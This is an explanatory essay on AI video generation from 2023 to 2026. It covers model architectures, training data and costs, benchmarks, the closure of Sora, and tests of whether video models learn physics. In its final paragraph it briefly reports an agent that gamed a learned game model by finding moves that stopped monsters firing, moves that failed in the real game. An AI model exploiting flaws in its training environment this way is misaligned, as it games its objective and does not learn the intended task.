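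The model runs two transformers side by side, one with 14 billion parameters for the picture and one with 5 billion for the sound. Sound needs fewer because it is much simpler to represent. Each sound token covers a twenty-fifth of a second, so a 20-second clip has about 500 of them. In every layer, each transformer uses information from the other through attention. This attention takes into account each token's timing but not its position on the screen, which helps the model place the sound of a slammed door at the moment the door shuts.

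The system applies guidance to this exchange as well as to the prompt:

$$\hat u=u(c,m)+s_c\,[u(c,m)-u(\varnothing,m)]+s_m\,[u(c,m)-u(c,\varnothing)]$$

In this formula, $u(c,m)$ is one transformer's estimate, given the prompt $c$ and the information $m$ from the other transformer, and $\hat u$ is the version the system uses. The weight $s_c$ sets the influence of the prompt, and $s_m$ sets that of the other transformer. HaCohen and colleagues set both weights to 3 for the picture, and set $s_c$ to 7 and $s_m$ to 3 for the sound. They observed that raising $s_m$ improved the match between picture and sound.

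Other systems use a single transformer. JavisDiT++, for example, puts sound and video tokens into one sequence, and daVinci-MagiHuman, which *Vorch-Omni* (2026) describes, also includes the text. In both designs it is hard to tell how much the sound and picture depend on each other, a question that *Beyond Co-Generation* (2026) raises. The sound and picture follow the same prompt, so a request for a barking dog could produce a dog and a bark without any exchange of information between the two. Precise timing, such as lips that match each syllable, would be better evidence of coordination.

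Conversations remain difficult. LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character, and *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that ByteDance's joint model makes lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers.

The comparison can't go much deeper because the companies behind several leading models disclose so little. HaCohen and colleagues released LTX-2's parameters and code, but they note that the architecture of Google's Veo 3 remains closed. ByteDance's introduction to Seedance 2.0 calls the architecture "unified" and large-scale but doesn't give the model's size or explain how the parts fit together. We can learn from open models which methods work, but not whether the closed models use them.

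### Reference images, clips and edits

A particular face or camera movement is hard to describe in words, so Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three sound recordings along with the text prompt. It generates 4 to 15 seconds of video with stereo sound, at up to 720p. Alibaba's Wan 2.5 also takes text, images and sound, according to the survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026).

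Bar-Tal and colleagues describe one way to add such inputs. Besides the noisy video, Lumiere can receive a second video that contains only the parts the user supplied, and a mask that marks where those parts are. To animate a photograph, the user supplies it as the first frame and leaves the rest blank. To replace a dress, the user supplies the whole clip except the dress. Further training teaches the model to copy the supplied parts and generate the rest.

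A reference photo of a person needs different training, because the person should move, turn and appear in new places. Meta trained a version of Movie Gen on images of people paired with videos of the same people, so that it learned to keep the face and change everything else. Keeping several people consistent at once is harder. *Omni-Customizer* (2026) notes that most models for generating sound and picture together were built for general use, and that researchers had rarely studied scenes where several specific people interact. ByteDance lists consistency among several subjects as a weakness of Seedance 2.0.

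To edit video with Sora, OpenAI used an existing method, SDEdit. SDEdit adds some noise to a clip and then removes it under a new prompt. The broad layout survives the noise, while the style or setting can change. The method gives little control over which details stay the same. Meta trained another version of Movie Gen to follow instructions such as "Change background to a city park with a lake" and leave the rest of the clip alone.

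Conversational editing repeats this process. The user asks for a change, watches the result and asks for another, and each new clip becomes the input for the next edit. Seedance 2.0 can change a chosen character, action or part of the plot this way, but ByteDance acknowledges that the model still needs to improve at complex edits.

### Longer and live video

A model that generates a clip as one block finishes all its frames together, so viewers can't watch any of it until the whole clip is ready. That rules out live video, which has to respond to what a user does. Generating everything at once also means that long videos take a lot of computation. HaCohen and colleagues found that LTX-2's clips could drift, lose synchronisation or become repetitive beyond about 20 seconds.

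The alternative is to generate frames in order, one at a time or in short groups, much as an LLM generates text. Blattmann and colleagues did an early version of this in 2023, training a model to continue from one or two existing frames and then repeatedly giving it the end of its own output to continue from. It produced driving videos several minutes long. Sora and Seedance 2.0 can also continue an existing clip.

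This greatly reduces the computation needed for long videos. A 64-second video has sixteen times as many pairs of tokens as a 16-second one if the model treats it as a single block, but only about four times as many if the model generates it in four parts. But each part depends only on the frames carried over from the one before. If a red car leaves the picture and those frames don't show it, nothing in the model's input indicates that it should be red when it returns. Errors can also build up because the model learns from real footage but has to continue from its own, the same problem Bar-Tal and colleagues described with filling in frames.

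Live video also requires changes inside the model. Movie Gen's attention runs in both directions, so early frames can depend on later ones. In a live system the later frames don't exist yet, so attention can only cover what came before, as in most LLMs. The autoencoder also has to process frames in order. CogVideoX and LTX-2 already have encoders in which later frames don't affect the latent for earlier ones.

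The model must also generate frames at least as fast as the viewer watches them. The 121 frames in the LTX-2 speed test last about five seconds at 24 frames a second. At 1.22 seconds per step, the system would have time for only four steps, even without the second estimate that guidance requires. Movie Gen, by comparison, takes 50 steps. One way to close the gap is distillation, which trains a model to do in a few steps what another does in many.

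## Why has AI video improved so fast since 2023?

AI video improved quickly because companies trained bigger models for longer, used footage that software had filtered and described, and built on models that other teams had published. Clips have grown from 3 or 4 seconds in 2023 to between 10 and 30 seconds, but users probably notice the sound, more consistent characters, easier editing and lower prices more than the extra length.

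### From Sora's preview to Gemini Omni

| Model | Date | Longest single clip | Resolution | Sound | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (OpenAI), preview | February 2024 | 1 minute | 1080p | No | Selected testers |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | June 2024 | 2 minutes announced, 10 seconds in the app | 1080p announced | No | China, then worldwide |
| Sora, release | December 2024 | 20 seconds | 1080p | No | ChatGPT subscribers, but not in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area |
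| Veo 2 (Google) | April 2025 | 8 seconds | 720p | No | Developers |
| Veo 3 (Google) | May 2025 | 8 seconds | 720p at first | Yes | Google subscribers |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | 25 seconds | 1080p | Yes | People with an invitation, in the US and Canada |
| Gen-4.5 (Runway) | December 2025 | 10 seconds | 720p | Added later | Runway subscribers |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | February 2026 | 15 seconds | 720p | Yes | ByteDance's customers |
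| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | 2026 | 10 seconds | 720p | Yes | Google subscribers, and anyone on YouTube Shorts |
| H3 (MiniMax) | 2026 | 15 seconds | 768p when run at home | Yes | Anyone, as open weights |
| FLUX 3 (Black Forest Labs) | July 2026 | 20 seconds | 1080p | Yes | Early-access customers |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 15 seconds | 720p, enlarged to 4K | Yes | Developers, and anyone with a Google account |

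OpenAI previewed minute-long Sora clips but never sold clips that long. When Sora went on sale, the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan offered 5-second clips at 720p and the $200 Pro plan offered 20-second clips at 1080p, according to BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public*. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, released the same day as MiniMax's H3, makes 30-second clips with sound, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*.

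According to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*, Google described the 10-second limit on Gemini Omni Flash as a deliberate choice to make the tool easier to offer to a mass audience, not a technical limit. This is believable because the computation needed for a clip grows faster than the clip's length, so a company may be able to generate longer clips but find them too expensive to offer to everyone.

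Users can make a clip longer by extending it. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, from August 2026, describes extensions in 10-second steps up to 40 seconds in total. Earlier Google models used only the final second of the existing video when they continued it, while Omni 1.1 can use the last ten. Anything that left the picture five seconds before the extension starts is therefore still in the model's input, so it is more likely to look the same when it returns.

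Resolution has hardly risen since Sora's preview. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* notes that Omni 1.1 generates video at 360p or 720p and then enlarges it to 1080p or 4K. "4K" in an advertisement may therefore describe the file's resolution more than the detail the model created.

Sound changed the products much more. Veo 3 and Sora 2 added speech and sound effects in 2025, and by 2026 this was normal. FLUX 3 produces lip-synced dialogue in more than 14 languages. Editing also became easier. In 2023, people who disliked one detail usually had to generate the whole clip again. According to Mediasat, a television and technology news site, Omni 1.2 Flash lets them make a cheap draft, ask for a different background or product, and enlarge the version they like. Google acknowledges that the model still struggles with fast sports, rapid script changes and complex physics.

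### More computing power

The best-known evidence that computing power matters is a set of clips in OpenAI's report on Sora. OpenAI generated the same scene at different stages of training, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same so that only the training differed. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood* explains that the clips show the model after a base amount of computation, 4 times that amount and 32 times that amount. OpenAI found that quality improved markedly as computation increased.

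This comparison is fair because it keeps the noise and the prompt fixed, but a few clips that OpenAI picked are weak evidence. OpenAI published no scores and didn't disclose the base amount of compute, so outsiders can't work out how much another doubling would improve the results. In *Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI again credited larger-scale training, for the first Sora's ability to treat hidden objects as still existing.

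Open-Sora is a series of open video models from the company HPC-AI Tech. Version 1.2, from June 2024, had 1.1 billion parameters and took 35,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100s, according to *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024). *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) reports that version 2.0 took 4,160 chip-days, or about 100,000 chip-hours, on the newer H200. On VBench, an automatic test of video quality, the series went from 4.52 points behind OpenAI's Sora to 0.69 behind.

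The chip-hours nearly tripled, and the results improved a lot. But version 2.0 also had far more parameters, used new data and started from a strong image model. More computation was probably necessary for the improvement, though these figures don't show how much of it came from computation alone.

### Cleaner footage and machine-written captions

At the start of 2024, Moore worried that video on the web lacked the descriptions a model needs to connect words with events. Developers largely solved this problem by having other AI models write the descriptions. OpenAI trained a model to write detailed captions and ran it on every video in Sora's training set. OpenAI found that training on detailed captions made the generated videos follow the prompt more closely and improved their overall quality.

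The Open-Sora team has published its whole procedure for selecting training videos. It first discarded broken files, videos shorter than two seconds and those with a very low frame rate. Software then cut the rest at scene changes into clips of no more than eight seconds. Other programs scored each clip on its looks, amount of motion, blur, on-screen text and camera shake. The team raised the required scores from one stage of training to the next, leaving 70 million clips for the first stage, 10 million for the second and 5 million for the last.

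An open model then captioned most clips, describing the subjects, their actions, the background, the lighting, the camera movement and the style. For the final, high-resolution stage, the team paid for a stronger model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, because its captions contained fewer made-up details. The team also added each clip's motion score to its caption. The video model therefore learned to link the score to the amount of motion, and users could change the score to get a calmer or livelier video.

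Even simple choices about training data made a visible difference. Developers used to crop all their training videos to squares. When OpenAI compared a model trained on squares with one trained on videos in their original shapes, the model trained on squares sometimes left its subject half outside the frame.

The quantity of footage matters too, but it is harder to compare. Open-Sora 1.2 was trained on 80,000 hours of video, while FLUX 3 was trained on tens of millions of hours, according to Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*. That is more than a hundred times as much, partly because Open-Sora is a small open project and FLUX 3 comes from a well-funded company. The case for quality over quantity is also still partly a guess, because the Open-Sora team offered it as a hypothesis and didn't train a second model on unfiltered clips to test it.

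### What does it cost to train a video model?

One complete training run of Open-Sora 2.0 cost about $200,000, at a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | Clips | Chip-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| Text or image to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 384 | $18,400 |
| Text or image to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 1,536 | $73,700 |

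Nearly two-thirds of Open-Sora 2.0's training budget went on low-resolution video. Training on a 129-frame clip is 40 times slower at 768 pixels than at 256, and a model can learn how things move from the smaller version. The team also found that moving up to 768 pixels went much faster if the model received a still image along with the text. The image already shows what everything looks like, so the model mainly has to generate the motion. In normal use, Open-Sora 2.0 therefore makes a picture with the image generator Flux, then animates it.

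The team estimated that Meta's Movie Gen and another large model, Step-Video-T2V, cost 5 to 10 times as much, or roughly $1 million to $2 million each. These estimates are based on what the developers made public. The $200,000 covers only the final run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and the cost of the models that the team took from others. The resulting model makes silent five-second clips, so the figure is a poor guide to the budget for a leading 2026 model.

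### Tuning and distillation

After the main training run, developers can tune a model on human preferences. People pick the better of two clips, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the video model to produce clips that this network scores highly. Distillation mainly speeds up generation by reducing the number of steps. Going from 50 steps to 4 removes more than 90% of the transformer's computation on each clip.

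It is hard for outsiders to judge how much either has contributed. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) called Sora Turbo, the version that went on sale that December, significantly faster than the preview but didn't explain how it was sped up. Nine months later, the company wrote that both the main training and the tuning that follows it were still in their infancy for video, compared with language. If so, tuning is a better reason to expect further progress than an explanation of the progress so far.

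### Rivals and shared parts

In 2023 Google, Meta and ByteDance did not release their best video models. Holding them back became harder once competitors began releasing theirs. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, let people use Kling six months before Sora went on sale. *The Dawn of Video Generation* lists four open projects that appeared between March and August 2024, including Open-Sora, CogVideoX and EasyAnimate. EasyAnimate could already make six-second clips at 24 frames a second.

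Open releases also gave other teams parts to build with. Open-Sora 2.0 started from Flux, an image model published by Black Forest Labs, and initially used the autoencoder from Tencent's open model HunyuanVideo. Without these, the team would have had to train its own image model and autoencoder before starting on video. The evidence for this driver is among the clearest, because anyone can see which parts the team reused.

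By 2026 an open model had reached the top of a major ranking. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, placed MiniMax's H3 first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for animating images. H3 has 33 billion parameters, and anyone can train it further on their own characters or style. But MiniMax did not release the part that produces higher resolution or the part that prepares prompts and reference material, and only companies with revenue below $20 million may use the model commercially.

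Other companies have been slower to share their models. Black Forest Labs launched FLUX 3 in July without downloadable versions, which it promised for later in the year. VentureBeat noted their absence with some disappointment in *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3*.

### How do people measure the quality of a video?

Artificial Analysis ranks video models by blind votes. A voter sees two clips made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and picks one. The votes then determine an Elo rating, a type of score that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that a voter prefers A is:

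$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the leading model about 64% of the time. With a lead of 20 points, that falls to 53%, so the first-place model may be only barely more popular than the second.

Such votes show which clip people like better, which is hard to program a computer to judge. But voters see a few seconds of video at a time, and don't find out whether the model can bring the same character back in the next scene, how many attempts a usable clip takes, or what it costs. They may also prefer a pretty clip to one with more believable motion. And if developers tune a model to please human raters, it will tend to do well when other people vote, regardless of the tuning's other effects.

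Video model rankings go out of date quickly. Sora 2 impressed many people in autumn 2025, but the following spring its better version, Sora 2 Pro, ranked only 19th for text-to-video, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google were among those ahead of it.

Developers also publish Elo ratings from their own tests, which deserve less trust. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* reports that the company ranked FLUX 3 first for text-to-video with 1,135 points, ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, H3 and Seedance 2.0. The company chose the prompts, the rivals and the judges. Seedance 2.5 was already out but isn't among the models The Decoder names. Readers also can't compare the 1,135 with a rating on Artificial Analysis, because an Elo rating is meaningful only relative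 to the other models in the same vote.

Developers can test their own models carefully, as the Open-Sora 2.0 team did. Ten professional evaluators compared clips from 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. The team generated only one clip per prompt with each model, so it couldn't pick out its best attempts. Open-Sora 2.0 beat each of the leading models in the test, including Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, faithfulness to the prompt and motion. However, the team wrote the prompts itself, and the clips were only five or six seconds long.

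VBench replaces the voters with software. Its programs check, for example, whether a subject keeps its appearance, whether the picture flickers and whether the requested objects appear. This is cheap enough to repeat during training, and every model faces the same prompts. The results form a quality score and a semantic score, which measures how well the video matches the text. *Open-Sora* (2024) gives the results for three early versions:

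| Version | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 78.82 | 64.28 | 75.91 |
| 1.1 | 77.74 | 67.36 | 75.66 |
| 1.2 | 81.35 | 73.39 | 79.76 |

The totals fit a formula in which quality counts four times as much as meaning:

$$\text{total}=\frac{4\times\text{quality}+\text{semantic}}{5}$$

Because of this weighting, version 1.1 received a lower total than version 1.0, even though it scored about three points higher on following prompts and only one point lower on quality. Someone who cares mostly about getting what they asked for would have ranked version 1.1 higher. VBench also examines short clips and doesn't measure sound, which has become one of the main differences between products. A filmmaker might therefore not find Open-Sora 2.0 and OpenAI's Sora nearly equal, even though their scores differ by only 0.69 points.

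### The price of a clip

In April 2025, Google charged developers $0.35 per second of silent 720p video from Veo 2, according to *Google's Veo 2 becomes widely available as it teases Gemini 2.5 Flash* (Android Central, 2025). Google Cloud gives a price of $0.10 per second for Gemini Omni Flash video with sound. Omni 1.2 Flash now costs $0.07 per second, 80% less than Veo 2 cost 19 months earlier.

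FLUX 3 cost more, at $2.55 for fifteen seconds of HD video and $4.35 for Full HD, or $0.90 in draft mode. Google also offered cheaper drafts, with 360p video from Omni 1.1 costing about $0.03 a second.

At these prices, the 120-minute film that Scott Alexander imagined would need 480 clips of 15 seconds each, which would cost $504. Even if the filmmaker threw away nine clips out of ten, the footage would cost about $5,000, which is tiny for a feature film. The price of generation no longer prevents such a film, but making 480 clips fit together is harder.

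A low price doesn't prove that video is cheap to generate, because the company may be selling at a loss to win customers. OpenAI, for example, had large losses on Sora.

### Why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with a social app that let people put themselves and their friends into short videos. OpenAI thought the model might be video's "GPT-3.5 moment", a reference to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The app topped Apple's download charts and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

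Interest in the Sora app faded within months. The Decoder, citing an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, reported that the app peaked at about a million users, then fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. By January, downloads had dropped by 45%. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The website and app shut down on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the last day developers could use the model in their own products.

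Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to the Journal. With 500,000 users, that is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of ChatGPT Plus. The losses were this high partly because people with an invitation could make about five 10-second videos a day for free. Five such videos would cost $5 at the price Google later charged for Omni Flash.

Forbes put the cost of making the videos far higher, at $15 million a day, and Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) repeated that figure. Revenue can't account for the difference, because even a million users paying for the $200 plan would have brought in less than $7 million a day. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or they describe different periods. Both support an OpenAI executive's description of the economics as "completely unsustainable".

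OpenAI could perhaps have afforded to lose $1 million a day, but it was short of chips. Chips used to make videos were unavailable for its coding tools and business products, which brought in more money and faced pressure from Anthropic. Before the announcement, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business, code-named Spud. The Sora team proposed a new video model that would work inside ChatGPT, but because of the cost of training it, the company dropped video generation altogether.

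OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Sora had brought copyright disputes, and some people at OpenAI worried that low-quality clips would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI told Axios that the researchers would keep working on simulating the world, now to help robots with physical tasks.

The closure also ended OpenAI's agreement with Disney. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a three-year deal that would let people make videos using any of more than 200 characters, including ones from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney planned to show some of the videos on its streaming service and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal never formally closed and no money changed hands, as City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset* reports.

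Sora failed partly because it cost too much, and by the time it closed it had also fallen well behind its rivals in blind votes. But a better model would have faced much the same problem. People enjoyed making the videos for a few weeks, but most didn't want to pay for them, and each new clip used expensive computing power. Millions of people came back to ChatGPT every day for answers, and OpenAI expected the same of video. Sora's downloads in its first weeks couldn't show whether people would keep using it.

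The closure is weaker evidence about AI video in general. Google has kept releasing models and lowering prices. It can add video to services that already have users and other income, such as YouTube, Google Ads and its office software, so it doesn't need people to open a separate video app every day. Whether Google profits from the clips themselves is unknown.

OpenAI still does some work on moving images. In November 2026 it added short, silent animations to ChatGPT's image generator, as ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) describes. Sora may also return under another owner. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* first reported the plan in October. According to IT之家's summary, *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026), OpenAI was in talks to hand the model to a start-up that would offer it as a professional film-making tool. A studio that would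 otherwise pay a camera crew can afford far more for a clip than someone making one for fun.

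## Do video models learn how the physical world works?

Video models learn many regularities in how things move, but in tests their videos often break physical laws under unfamiliar conditions. The question became prominent in February 2024, when OpenAI previewed Sora and called scaling up video models a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world".

OpenAI's evidence was a selection of clips. People and objects stayed consistent in three dimensions as the camera moved around them. A painter's strokes remained on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks. If the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated both the game's world and a player moving through it. OpenAI hadn't built in any geometry or concept of an object. But it admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong, that food didn't always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes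 appeared from nowhere.

Realistic clips don't prove that a video model has learned how the physical world works, because it could make them by recombining footage from its training data. A simulator also has to produce the right outcome in situations that weren't in that data, and change the outcome when a condition changes. For example, a ball rolling faster than any in the training videos should keep rolling at that speed, and objects should fall more slowly if the scene moves to the Moon.

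*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments about whether a model can learn how the physical world works by watching video. Optimists argue that a model can't predict the next frame well without learning that things fall or that juice colours water, and that LLMs learned a great deal from a similarly simple task. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't try things out, so it can't easily separate causes from coincidences. For example, it may see umbrellas and wet streets together thousands of times, but it can't open an umbrella to test whether that causes rain.

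### Balls inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained small video models from scratch on videos of simulated balls, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The videos showed one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways and falling. The models had the same general design as Sora. They received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

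Software then measured the balls' velocities and calculated the average error:

$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v_t^i$ is the velocity of ball $i$ in frame $t$ of the generated video, and $\hat v_t^i$ is the correct velocity.

For one ball moving at constant speed, a model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 within the range of speeds and sizes it had seen. That is almost perfect, since the simulator's own videos have a measured error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither a larger model nor a hundred times as much data reliably reduced it.

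The errors followed a pattern that Kang and colleagues call "case-based" behaviour, in which the model copies the most similar training example. They trained one model only on fast balls, moving in both directions. When they gave it a slow ball moving to the right, the ball sometimes turned round and went left. They trained another model on red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it immediately turned the ball into a blue square, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this kind. Colour mattered most in determining similarity, followed by size, velocity and shape.

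The models were much better at combining familiar things in new ways. In a second simulator, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which fell and hit each other. People judged 67% of the clips with new combinations implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

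These were very small models in a two-dimensional world. A commercial model is trained on so much footage that fewer situations fall outside its range, but it's hard to tell what happens when one does. Khanbayov and Kurban's *PhysWeep* (2026) tested the idea on publicly available models. Of 110 LTX-Video clips meant to show a pendulum outside the normal range, only one passed the study's checks.

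### Comparing generated videos with filmed experiments

To test commercial models, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments from three angles, twice each. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. Each model received either the first three seconds or a single frame and had to generate the next five seconds.

Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares where, when and how much things move, as well as the pixels themselves. To compare locations, software marks the area $R$ where something moved in the real video and the area $G$ where something moved in the generated one, then calculates their overlap:

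$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R\cup G|}$$

If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33. A final score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the filmed one as a second take of the same experiment is.

The best of the eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. An LLM asked to pick the generated video from a pair was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a clip from Runway's Gen-3, every frame looks fine, but the sequence is impossible. A burning match touches water and a candle appears out of nowhere, which the match then lights.

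Sora's score probably makes its physics look worse than it was, because the benchmark penalises cuts and camera movement, which Sora often added. Some of the prompts were also unclear. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found problems in 69 of 198 prompts and removed irrelevant movement from 59 reference videos. On the corrected videos, better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5. With the new prompts, the best of six models, xAI's Grok Imagine Video, scored 34.8. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original version, where the record was 62.6, because the two versions use different formulas.

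The audit also found that Sora 2 had become worse. It scored 40.6 in a single run with the old prompts in October 2025, but 15.7 the following April. A score for a commercial model may therefore not describe the version people use a few months later.

### Tasks nobody trained the model to do

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested whether Google's Veo 3 could solve problems by generating a video from a picture and an instruction. In one task, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall. With ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

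Allowing ten attempts per maze raises the success rate a lot, since a model with a one-in-seven chance on each independent attempt would solve about 79% of equally hard mazes. But a new maze needs its own path, so copying a similar training video would rarely work. The result is good evidence that Veo 3 learned something more general.

Veo 3 could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but did worse than chance on those that involved rotation or reflection. It also failed to plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

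An LLM may explain some of the successes. Google's service uses one to rewrite the prompt first, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so the video model seems to have solved those itself. Their evidence about physics is weaker. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, judged a dozen clips per task of things like floating and burning objects, but didn't measure the motion.

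### How well do the 2026 models do?

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 40 simple experiments in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*. Each model made four videos of each experiment. They chose relationships that software can check without knowing the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing, whatever its speed. Physics makes up 85% of the total score and consistency makes up 15%. Consistency means that objects persist and the scene doesn't jump. The physics part counts only if the clip scores at least 80 out of 100 for consistency.

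| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Water finds the same level in connected vessels | 97.01 | 98.16 |
| Light reflects from a mirror | 96.15 | 49.82 |
| Floating ice melts | 95.61 | 0.00 |
| A ball falls freely | 29.50 | 25.84 |
| Two equal masses collide | 25.37 | 26.06 |
| Ice with a stone inside melts | 15.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 40 | 57.76 | 54.89 |

All eight models did well on the connected vessels, where little has to move. Every free-fall clip passed the consistency check, but the average score was only 26.61.

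In one of the two ice experiments, plain floating ice melts and the water level should stay the same. In the other, the ice has a heavy stone inside, and the level should fall as the stone sinks. Seedance 2.5 was almost perfect on the first and got no points for physics on the second. A model that always kept the water level the same would produce the same result.

When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos, their software agreed with a human rater's ordering 51.6% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 56.6% of the time, so the small gap between Seedance and H3 means little. Their test also left out Google's and OpenAI's models, but Sora 2 and Veo 3 had a similar weakness in Pothiraj and colleagues' *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026). Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects but 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68.

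Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, tested whether changing the physical conditions in a prompt changes the motion in the video. They gave ten models a starting picture and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction and initial speed. They estimated the gravity in each video by running the same scene in a physics simulator with many values and picking the one that best matched the motion. When the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², objects in H3's video fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's. Across the ten models, the gravity in the videos had almost no correlation with the gravity in the prompt.

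Li and colleagues also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, while a slower one leaves it on the table. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 did best, getting both scenes right in 42.1% of pairs. H3 was better at single scenes near the tipping point but got only 18.7% of pairs right with the same type of prompt.

Measuring similarity to a real video would have hidden these failures. Repeating the first frame matched the correct video's pixels better than any of the ten models did. Jain and Wu's *RigidBench* (2026) found that two versions of Seedance 2.0 moved objects along the most accurate paths but scored lowest on a standard measure of image similarity.

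### Imitation or partial rules?

The failures that developers admit fit the idea that models imitate familiar footage. According to The Decoder's *Runway’s Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark* (2025), Runway acknowledged that in Gen-4.5 a door may open before anyone pushes the handle and objects can vanish after something briefly hides them. Actions also succeed too often, so a badly aimed shot may still go in. One likely reason is that people film and share good shots more often than bad ones. In the door example, nothing in the design of a model that generates all its frames together forces the cause to come before the effect.

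Newer models still have such problems. Mediasat lists fast sport and complex physics among the admitted weaknesses of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Both involve quick interactions in which a small difference can change what happens next.

But pure copying doesn't explain the mazes or the new combinations of objects. Kang's models could also handle unseen speeds if the training data included speeds slightly above and below them. A model can learn a rule that works between familiar examples but fails beyond them. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) also found partial learning in six video models trained on an object hanging in an earthquake, using only the ordinary flow-matching loss. The models learned a law of the object's motion but failed to make it swing when they started from a single frame.

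More suitable training data can help. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan 2.2 on simulated videos with prompts that specified the physical conditions. On types of interaction it hadn't trained on, the model's error in gravity fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, and its error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. Part of the original problem may therefore have been language, since few captions on the web include the strength of gravity. But the new interactions used familiar objects and ranges of gravity and speed, so the results don't show that the model can handle values outside those ranges. Even when the physical values were more accurate, the videos didn't always show the right events.

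I think partial rules are the better explanation, with imitation taking over where the rules run out.

### Can agents practise in generated worlds?

A video model usually receives its instructions once, at the start. An interactive world model also receives an action at each step and predicts what happens next:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t,a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $p$ is the probability of each possible next frame. The action may be a driver turning the wheel or a command to a robot's arm. This connects video models to agents, because an agent can choose an action, receive the next frame and choose again. A robot could practice this way and make thousands of mistakes without breaking anything.

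Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, takes a text prompt and generates a world that a user can move through in real time for a few minutes. DeepMind also had an agent pursue goals in these worlds. This shows that an agent can act in them, but not that practicing there makes it better at real tasks.

Other systems have shown some transfer. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of a video game, and it could then play the real game. At first, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, which didn't work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random reduced this problem.

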